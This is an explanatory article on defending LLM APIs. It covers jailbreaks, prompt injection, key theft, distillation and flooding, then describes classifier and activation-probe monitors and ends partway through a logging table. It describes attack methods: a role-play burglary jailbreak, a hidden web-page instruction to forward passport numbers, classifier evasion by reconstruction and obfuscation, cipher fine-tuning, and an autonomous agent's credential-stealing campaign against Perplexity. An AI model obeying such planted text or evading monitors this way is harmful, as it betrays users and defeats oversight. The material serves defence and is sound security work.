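# Defending LLM APIs against abusive inputs: screening, logging, blocking access and hardening after an attack

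## LLM APIs, their keys and the ways they are abused

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most software uses an LLM through an application programming interface (API), a network address where a program sends text and receives the model's output. The company that runs the model and sells this access is the provider. The best-known providers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a bank's help chat, is a deployer. Customers generally pay by the token, and a secret string called an API key identifies which account to charge for each request.

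Access to an LLM API is worth stealing and misusing. People can use the same API that serves customers to get help with a burglary, copy the model's skills cheaply, or get free computing at another company's expense. Defending against this requires ordinary computer security, such as revoking leaked keys, but also newer methods, because the hostile input is often a well-formed paragraph of plain English.

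### The path of one request

Suppose a travel agency runs a help chat on its website, and a customer asks about a refund. The agency's server adds its own standing instructions, and perhaps the refund policy, to the question and sends it all to the provider with the agency's key. The agency knows who the customer is and what they asked yesterday, but the provider doesn't unless the agency passes that information on.

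The provider first checks the key, which is sent in a request header as a bearer credential, so anyone who presents it gets access. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the usage then counts towards a particular organisation and project. At this point the provider knows which account will pay and which network address the request came from, but it can't tell whether the sender is the key's owner or a thief who copied it.

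A rate limit caps how much an account may send in a given time. OpenAI counts both requests and tokens, and blocks further traffic when an account reaches either limit. For example, an account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach its limit with 20 very short messages. The API then returns error 429 instead of an answer. OpenAI keeps these counts per organisation and per project, not per end user, so they don't distinguish one hostile customer of the travel agency from the others. OpenAI therefore advises deployers to limit their own users' usage.

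A rate limit mostly slows an attacker down, and it doesn't affect an attack that works on the first try. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 tries. At one try a minute, that takes about a week.

Input screening is the first step that examines the text itself, usually with a classifier, a separate model that scores the text for signs of abuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known bad ones. At this stage the provider has the whole request, including whatever the agency pasted in, but not the model's answer. If each request is checked alone, the conversation's history is missing too, which is why some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

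The model then reads the bundle and either answers or refuses. Output screening checks the model's response, which is often easier to judge than the question, because a cryptic question can produce a plain answer. But screening takes time, and many applications show text as the model produces it, so the customer may see harmful text before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a mode that holds back every token until a check passes. Filtering the stream piece by piece is faster, but OWASP warns that a secret split across two pieces can get past the filter.

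Billing is the last step. The provider counts the tokens and charges the account, which it can do without the text itself. The bill is a crude way to detect abuse, but it may be the first visible sign that a company's key has leaked. OpenAI's *Production best practices* describes alerts for when spending passes a chosen sum and hard limits that stop the traffic.

### What the provider and the deployer can each do

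The provider and the deployer each have only part of the information. The deployer can log its users' names and sessions, the documents its application retrieved, and every call the model made to an outside tool such as an email account. It can block a user, withdraw a document, switch off a tool, rewrite the instructions it gives the model, and add its own filters. On some services it can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on the deployer's own examples, but it cannot retrain the provider's classifiers or underlying model.

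The provider can do both, and it can also close accounts and revoke keys. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do because it can correlate events across all of them. A single deployer cannot tell whether an odd prompt in its logs also reached other companies.

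How much customer data a provider keeps depends on its contracts. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier scores, and are kept for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, so attacks found in the logs are not automatically used to train defences.

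The two views are linked by the safety identifier, a code the deployer sends with each request to stand for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string that does not itself name the person. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing the same kind of code to Anthropic and Meta as well.

Under OpenAI's rules for a group of models that includes GPT-6 Cyber, an entire organisation can lose access if it sends no user identifiers and its suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds set thresholds. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The travel agency might then lose one customer instead of its whole help chat. It would still have to stop that customer from opening a new account, because OpenAI can also withdraw access from an organisation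 whose users keep breaking the rules.

### Five kinds of abuse

A **jailbreak** is an input written to make a model give help that its provider trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask the travel agency's chat to play a retired burglar in a novel and, over ten messages, steer the character towards explaining how to disable a particular hotel's door locks. The people harmed are outsiders, in this case the hotel's guests. The evidence is in the text of the messages and often in their order. OWASP describes models that refuse on the first turn and comply by the tenth. The responder has to block the user and then deal with the wording that worked, because others can copy it.

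In **prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them against the interests of its user or deployer. For example, a hotel might add white text on a white background to its web page, telling any AI assistant to forward the traveller's passport number to a certain address. The traveller, who asked an innocent question, is the victim, so blocking their account would punish the wrong person. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises blocking or stripping the malicious source so that the system cannot retrieve it again. If the model has misused a tool, the Centre advises disabling the tool or making it read-only. The evidence is in the retrieved page and the record of tool calls.

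OWASP uses the terms a little differently and classes jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection. For a responder, it is more useful to distinguish between a user who attacks through the model and a third party who attacks the user.

Security practitioners rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications in OWASP's 2026 Top 10, although it would not make the list on raw incident counts alone (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). OWASP explains that teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the public count would look the same if successful attacks were rare, so the ranking is better read as expert judgement than as a measurement.

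Requests made with a **stolen key** may be entirely innocent in content. For example, a developer at the agency might publish code with the key still in it, and within days a stranger could be running a homework service on the agency's account. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and stolen keys are bought and sold. The agency pays the bill and may also be blamed for whatever the stranger's customers ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The signs are a jump in volume, unfamiliar network addresses or use at strange hours. The key has to be revoked quickly, but the account should stay open with a new one. Revocation at OpenAI takes effect within seconds, so most of the delay is in detecting the theft.

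**Illicit distillation** is the covert, large-scale collection of a model's outputs to train another model without permission. For example, sixty new accounts might together request worked solutions to half a million mathematics problems, at an even pace, day and night, without any single request looking suspicious. The provider loses what it spent on developing the model, and the public may lose too if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. According to OWASP, a provider that allows intensive use will find this hard to prevent, because detection relies on spotting heavy use across a wide range of inputs, and many honest customers fit that description. Closing one account achieves little, so the provider has to find the whole group of accounts, as Anthropic and others tried to do with the campaigns of 2026.

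The last kind is **flooding** that runs up cost. A rival of the travel agency might write a script that asks its chat, thousands of times an hour, for a day-by-day itinerary through every town in France. The agency pays for each request, and real customers have to wait. Security writers call this "denial of wallet". It doesn't always take many requests, since some inputs are built to make the model compute for as long as possible. The attack shows up most clearly in token counts and bills, and the defense is to block the source and cap how much any one request or user can consume. A hard spending limit also stops the bill from growing, but it shuts off the help chat for everyone, which still benefits the attacker.

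Real incidents combine these kinds of abuse. A thief may use a stolen key to send jailbreaks, and revoking the key does not stop others from using the same jailbreaks.

### Why ordinary input validation does not carry over whole

Web developers have dealt with hostile input for decades, and their best-known success is against SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with placeholders and supplying the values separately. The database then never interprets a value as an instruction, whatever the value contains. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets software determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins.

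In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompts have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. The model receives the developer's instructions and the hotel's web page as one run of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark which part is data, and providers can train models to give that part less weight. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the data. David C concludes that developers should treat an LLM as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and limit what it can do.

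Jailbreaks would remain a problem even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data, because they come from a user who is entitled to give instructions. "How do I open this lock without the key?" is a reasonable question from someone standing outside their own house, but a burglar could ask it in the same words, so no rule of syntax can separate the two. A list of forbidden phrases fails because an attacker can always reword the request.

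Some older input checks still work. Software can reject an oversized input, strip invisible characters and check that a tool call has the right form. It can also flag a word that mixes alphabets, because a Cyrillic "а" looks identical to a Latin one but defeats a simple word match. OWASP recommends using another language model to judge an input's meaning in high-risk settings, but notes that this is slower, costs more and is itself open to manipulation. The model also gives a degree of suspicion rather than the yes or no of a grammar check.

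### Flags, thresholds and the two error rates

Somebody therefore has to choose a number. The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag, and a flag records a suspicion, not a finding. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of truly abusive requests that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Here are invented counts for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive:

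| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 999 ÷ 99,900, or 1%. Still, only 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests, about one in twelve, are abusive, because harmless requests are so much more common. A higher threshold would avoid many of the 999 false positives but miss more of the abusive requests.

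A false positive rate per request also understates how many accounts get flagged. At a rate of 1% per request, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests can expect about ten flags, so a rule that suspends any customer after one flag would soon suspend most of the busy accounts. OWASP advises running the detector on normal traffic and setting the threshold where the false positive rate is still tolerable. Recall is harder to measure because the ten missed requests in the table raise no alarm. A defender can only estimate their number, for instance by sending test attacks.

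### The order of a response

Responding to a flag that looks serious takes six steps. They fit the framework in NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (Nelson et al.), which groups security work under six "Functions". Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

| Step | What the responder does | NIST Function |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Score inputs, watch usage and bills, take reports from outsiders | Detect |
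| Record | Keep logs in advance, then save the evidence before it expires | Protect, Respond |
| Sort | Decide which flags are attacks and which are urgent | Detect, Respond |
| Cut off | Revoke the key, block the account or remove the hostile document | Respond |
| Examine outputs | Establish what the attacker obtained | Respond |
| Repair | Restore service, update the filter, retrain the model | Respond, Recover, Identify |

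Identify appears in the last row because NIST places improvement under it. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues want responders to share lessons as soon as they find them, since recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their definition of an incident also includes breaches of acceptable use policies, so a successful jailbreak can qualify even though nobody broke into a computer.

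The order can change in practice. When a key has plainly leaked, its owner should revoke it first and review the flags afterwards. In other cases, a provider may prefer to watch a suspicious account for a few days to find the rest of the network. Nelson and colleagues treat this choice as a trade-off between learning about the attacker and getting back to normal.

NIST's guidance fits LLM abuse least well when it comes to examining outputs. After an ordinary intrusion, a company can rebuild a damaged system from a clean backup, but blocking an attacker's access to an LLM doesn't take back the answers the attacker already has. Someone therefore has to read those answers and judge how much they matter.

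## Checking inputs before and while the model answers

An LLM API checks each request first with fixed rules, because they take almost no compute, and then with trained classifiers. A classifier can only judge text that it receives in readable form, so the rule stage also has to decode and normalize the input.

### Fixed rules

A server can reject an oversized request by its length in bytes before processing it, then count the tokens in requests that pass. It needs both limits because a short string of rare characters can become many tokens. The travel agency doesn't need to accept a 50,000-token question about a refund in its help chat, and a 2,000-token limit would still allow a long complaint. The agency should set a separate limit on the total input it sends to the model, including retrieved pages and earlier messages, because it pays for all of it. It should also cap the length of the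 answer, since a user can request a 10,000-word itinerary in ten words.

A schema lists the fields a request may contain, with the type and range of each. The agency's server is safest when it takes only the customer's message from the browser and builds the rest of the request itself. If it forwards whatever fields arrive, a customer can pick a more expensive model, raise the cap on the answer's length or add a message disguised as the agency's instructions. The server can also check tool calls against a schema. If a hotel-search tool takes a city and two dates, the server can refuse any call that contains something else, regardless of why the model wrote it.

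Attackers also hide words from a filter by writing them in an unusual form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has several ways to write what looks like the same word. NFKC normalisation converts full-width letters and similar variants into their ordinary equivalents. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", which looks like the Latin "a" but is a separate letter, so the filter also needs a table of look-alikes. The filter also needs to decode web encodings, such as "%61" for "a", and base64, which turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It may have to decode several times, but it should cap the number of rounds so that attackers can't keep it busy with nested layers.

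A filter that strips every invisible character will damage legitimate messages, because Persian spelling uses one of these characters, the zero-width non-joiner, and many emoji depend on a related one. The filter also has to check the same text that the model will read. If it approves a cleaned copy but the model gets the original, an attacker can hide content in whatever the cleaning removed or changed.

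For uploads, a short list of permitted file types is safer than a long list of forbidden ones. The agency might accept only photographs and PDF tickets. The server should identify the type from the file's contents, because anyone can rename a program "ticket.pdf". It should also limit the file's size both before and after decompression. It then has to extract any text and run it through the same checks as a typed message. Otherwise a customer can get a blocked question past the checks by putting it in a PDF.

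Links need the most care, because a service that fetches a web page for a user makes the request from inside its own network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies a link that makes the server request an internal address outsiders cannot reach. A common target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a server information about itself and can provide credentials. On Amazon's cloud, its address is 169.254.169.254.

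To check a link safely, the server looks up the network address behind the link's host name, refuses internal addresses, and then connects to exactly the address it checked. If it looks the name up a second time to connect, an attacker can use DNS rebinding, which means returning a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. A page that passes the check can also redirect the server to an internal address, so the server must repeat the whole check at every redirect.

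### The attack on Perplexity

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and an agent platform, depended on such checks in the autumn of 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* (2026) reports that, from 24 October to 8 November, an attacker used an AI agent to try to break into Perplexity's servers and steal cloud credentials. The attacker wanted the credentials for LLMjacking on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon sells access to several companies' models.

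Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the agent began with a handful of throwaway accounts and few requests. On 2 November it switched to sweeps, the largest of which sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. On 3 November it sent two smaller waves of roughly 9,300 and 12,700 requests, each lasting 15 minutes. Press reports put the largest sweep at more than 200 requests a second, but it averaged about 62, so the higher figure can only describe a momentary peak. The sweep tried 28,000 addresses at which Perplexity's API might accept requests, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026).

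Over the whole campaign, the attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. If the largest sweep had been spread evenly across all of them, each account would have sent about 92 requests a minute and each address about 13. At that rate, a limit of 20 requests a minute per address would not have blocked any of the sweep's requests.

The sweeps included SSRF attempts against the metadata service and internal systems. The agent tried rebinding domains, redirect chains and other ways to bypass the filter, but Perplexity reports that its URL validation blocked them all. The agent also guessed the names of secret and configuration files in Perplexity's cloud storage. Amazon's audit log recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 names over 14 hours, but the agent opened no private files.

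Perplexity also credits its authorisation checks, which determine whether an account may perform a given action on a given object. These checks do not rely on detecting anything odd in the request, and they should refuse an account without permission even if it guesses a file name correctly. Perplexity's controls also blocked the agent's attempts to gain higher privileges and to reach other customers' data.

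The agent was unusually persistent. It ran on Cairn, an open-source framework that takes a goal from an operator, assigns tasks to AI agents and stores their findings. In one campaign, an agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours. Perplexity counted 37 lines of attack the agent had marked as dead ends, and later tasks went back to 19 of them. A human attacker might give up on a URL filter after trying the obvious tricks. An agent that keeps reworking its failed attempts would probably get past a filter that handles redirects but not DNS rebinding.

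Perplexity learned much of this from the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were publicly accessible. The files also describe break-ins at two other companies, one of which began with a working credential that had been deleted from a code repository but remained in its history. Perplexity notified both companies on 4 November, and neither has commented publicly. ThreatRoundup repeats Perplexity's warning that these findings come from the agent's own logs, which may overstate what happened. The warning is reasonable, since Cairn stores what its agents learn as "facts", and an agent can wrongly conclude that it got in. Perplexity is also the source for the account of its own defence, but it could check that account against its own logs.

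### Screening the input, the output and the whole exchange

The checks that Perplexity credits all worked without interpreting the meaning of text. A polite request for help with a chemical weapon contains no forbidden address and breaks no schema, so a provider needs a classifier trained on examples to catch it.

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used language models to generate examples of both kinds of content and trained two classifiers on them. One scored the prompt, and the other scored the answer alone as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

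*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's original classifier system and two ways around the original. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question through something harmless, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it, so the question reaches the input classifier only in fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so it lacks the context needed to interpret those words.

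Both tricks make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it, so "food flavouring" looks suspicious if the prompt has defined it as a reagent. Anthropic could use its input classifier for this without any special training. But the input classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the system cost about 50% more to run.

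To compare the two systems, Anthropic had red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, look for a single strategy that would extract answers to eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per query.

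A rate based on only two cases is uncertain, and the old and new systems guarded different Claude models. But the time attackers needed also suggests that the new system is harder to break. Under the old system, they found four strategies that got answers to all eight questions, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such strategy under the new system took 100 hours.

### What a cascade saves and what it misses

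Running a large exchange classifier on all traffic wastes compute if a lighter check can clear most of it first. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the large classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the second costs 100, and the first passes on 5% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is then:

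1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units

Running the second stage on everything would cost 100. Now suppose that 100 of the exchanges are abusive. If the first stage passes on 90 of them and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 81:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Of the 19 that escape, 10 never reach the second stage, and the second stage misses the other 9. The second 90% in this calculation is the recall among exchanges that the first stage passed on. If a provider measures each stage separately on all abusive traffic, multiplying the two figures gives the combined recall only when the stages' errors are independent. With 90% for each, the combined recall could be anywhere from 80%, if the stages miss entirely different exchanges, to 90%, if they miss the same ones.

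The cascade also reduces false positives. If 5% of harmless exchanges reach the second stage and that stage wrongly flags 2% of them, the system refuses 0.1% of harmless traffic.

Lowering the first stage's threshold catches more abuse but raises the average cost, which is 11 units if 10% of traffic goes to the second stage. An attacker could also raise the cost by sending masses of borderline text. If half of all traffic went to the second stage, the average would be 51 units. A provider should therefore decide in advance what to do when the second stage is full, because letting the surplus skip that check would give the attacker a way in.

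In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would use alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. With a newer second-stage model and other optimisations, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at about the same rate, 5 in 569,000 queries. None of them got detailed answers to all eight questions with one strategy, but experts outside the bounty programme did, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

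### Reading the model's activations

To save much more, Anthropic needed a far cheaper first stage, and it found one inside the model it was protecting. As an LLM processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, so the provider has already paid for most of the work. The simplest form, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

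z(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and z(t) is the score. A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a probability of harm. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

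A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, and one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore smooths the scores. In training, it averages each one with the 15 before it. Suppose a harmless text scores −4 on 15 tokens and, because of one odd word, +12 on the sixteenth. By itself, the last token would give a probability of harm of almost 100%. The average is −3, which gives about 5%. A passage that scores +2 on all 16 tokens averages +2, or 88%, so sustained evidence still raises the alarm. In live use the probe keeps a running average instead:

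average(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × average(t − 1)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest score counts. The probe then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The training labels pose another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange as it unfolds. For example, two conversations might open with the same harmless question about fertiliser before one of them turns to explosives. Ordinary training compares every token's score with the label for the whole exchange, so the shared opening counts as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, and the probe learns to rate it at 50%.

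Anthropic instead weights each token's error in proportion to e^(average score). Tokens that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so it can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation rightly gets a lot of weight, because in live use it would block everything that follows. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, which almost matched a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

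The finished system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow mode, which scores exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for all four designs.

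| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

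The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. The refusal rate also fell, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but most of that drop must have come from something other than the probe and the cascade, such as better training, different thresholds or a different mix of traffic. Anthropic's later version of the old two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the exchange classifier's rate was lower than the final system's.

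Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The lower rates in the table show how much a false positive rate can change when the same kind of classifier runs on other traffic.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no strategy that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that the classifiers work, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the subject Anthropic trained and tested them on. The results don't show how well the classifiers would stop the "retired burglar" in the travel agency's chat.

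### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

In the same month, Google published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, because people who defend a network also ask how to break into it.

The researchers' main difficulty was long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can work on short texts, but 100 hostile tokens in a document of 100,000 make up only 0.1% of the average. Training on long documents would help, at more than ten times the cost, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores. Their MultiMax design uses several sets of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each set and adds up these maxima. Harmless text around the attack no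 longer dilutes the signal. Another design computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which restores some of the protection that averaging gives against a single stray high score.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system accepts a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, treats one that scores above the upper threshold as an attack, and sends anything in between to an LLM to judge. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did on its own, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic's design runs a second check on every prompt with a high probe score. Google's avoids that expense for obvious attacks, but it has no way to correct the probe when a wrong score falls outside the two thresholds.

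The results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt to get past the defence. Giving the detector a secret key partially addresses this, because attackers cannot practise against an exact copy. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that more than halved the rate at which attacks practised in advance escaped detection.

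Reflection AI, the developer of a model called Beam, introduced its Iris Cyber Probe in November 2026. Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They designed it for agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools. A user may make twenty harmless requests and one harmful one in a session, and the model may refuse the harmful one. A single label for the whole session wouldn't show which request was harmful or whether the model refused it. The researchers therefore had an LLM divide each session into chunks of one request, action or explanation and label each chunk separately. They trained the probe on about a million of these chunks. It has only about 350,000 parameters, but it carries a memory from token to token, so its score can reflect something the user wrote many messages earlier.

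The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose LLM used as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the test set, slightly over the target.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because Reflection AI trained it on labels from the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The text monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests when false positives had to be rare. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

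Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on Beam. The agent had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts. The probe would have missed successes amounting to only 0.56% of all attempts, but these covered 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The agent had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would hold up against someone trying to evade it.

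In the speed tests, the server released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced Beam's output by 0.6% when the probe had a fifth graphics processor (GPU) to itself, separate from the four that ran the model. When the probe shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Comparing monitors

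Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.05% and Reflection AI's rate of 5.44% are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted refused queries in ordinary traffic, while Reflection AI counted flagged sessions, some of them over 200,000 tokens long, in a set of deliberately difficult cases. The Iris probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions at the same thresholds.

The measures of success also differ. Anthropic reports how often people who kept adapting their attacks found a serious hole in its defenses on weapons topics. Reflection AI reports the share of harmful chunks caught in recorded sessions about hacking. Google uses a weighted error that counts false alarms on harmless traffic most heavily. Each probe works only with the activations of the model it was built for, so the three cannot be run as they are on the same model. Alfano and colleagues tested designs related to Anthropic's and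 Google's, but trained them on their own data and did not reproduce the other companies' systems.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) offers a common test for misuse monitors. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include agents whose user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and agents that obey instructions hidden in an email or another tool result. The benchmark also measures when a monitor raises its first flag. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, at message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The first flag earns credit only if it falls between messages 25 and 68, because before then the agent has not committed to anything harmful, and afterwards the data is gone.

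Most monitors scored well on the usual measures, but their timing was poor. One that read the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of the split-up harmful tasks at some point, but only 16.6% within the right stretch of messages. The best monitor flagged about 50% within that stretch. Almost all of the shortfall came from flagging too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag is still a useful tip for a human reviewer with time to investigate, but it is weak grounds for cutting off an agent automatically.

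The results also depended on what the researchers asked the monitor to judge. On hidden instructions, when the same whole-conversation monitor judged the intent behind the tasks, it had a 52% chance of scoring a harmful transcript above a harmless one, little better than guessing. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, the figure rose to 98.5%. This fits prompt injection, where the harm lies in what the agent does.

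Even among monitors that judged actions, most flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step, although the researchers had set thresholds to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A provider that suspends accounts based on such flags would punish people whose requests its model had already refused.

One limit of the benchmark is that a single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' replies that complete the transcripts. Another is its 10% false positive rate, which is far higher than a provider could tolerate when blocking requests. It also covers only monitors that read text, so it cannot yet rank the three companies' probes. For now, a provider choosing between designs has to test them on its own traffic and have attackers try to get past them.

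### Uploaded fine-tuning data

A provider that sells fine-tuning also has to check the training examples customers upload, because those examples can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Checking them one at a time is not enough, since an attacker can build a data set in which every example looks harmless. In some attacks, for instance, the attacker trains the model on a cipher and later uses it to ask forbidden questions. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI agent that could inspect the data and question the model from before and after training. In one case the agent worked out a cipher from three examples, encoded a question about bomb-making and found that only the fine-tuned model answered it. Across eight kinds of attack, the agent detected 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive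 rate was measured on 100 audits of five harmless fine-tuned models, so 1% is a single audit. When the researchers allowed no false positives, the same setup detected only 6.2%. An agent like this can help a provider choose which fine-tuning jobs a person should review, but it misses too many attacks to approve jobs by itself.

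## What to log, and how logging changes during an attack

The checks described so far leave nothing to investigate unless the service keeps a log. An investigator can use a good log to find out who else sent the same attack, what the model revealed and which filter was running at the time. But the log will also contain customers' secrets, so a provider or deployer has to decide in advance what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it.

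### What to record

A log entry consists of metadata and content. Metadata is information about the request, such as who sent it and when. Content is the text, including the prompt, the answer and anything a tool returned. A service should store the two separately and link them with a request ID, so that it can delete the content sooner and let fewer people read it.

| Field | Kind | What an investigator can learn from it |
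|---|---|---|
| Request and session IDs | Metadata | Which requests belong to one conversation or agent task |
| Key ID, account and end-user code | Metadata | Whose access the sender used, and whom to block |
| Network address | Metadata | Whether the location is familiar, and which accounts share it |
| Time | Metadata | When the abuse began, and in what order things happened |
| Model and version | Metadata | Whether the sender chose a model with weaker safeguards |
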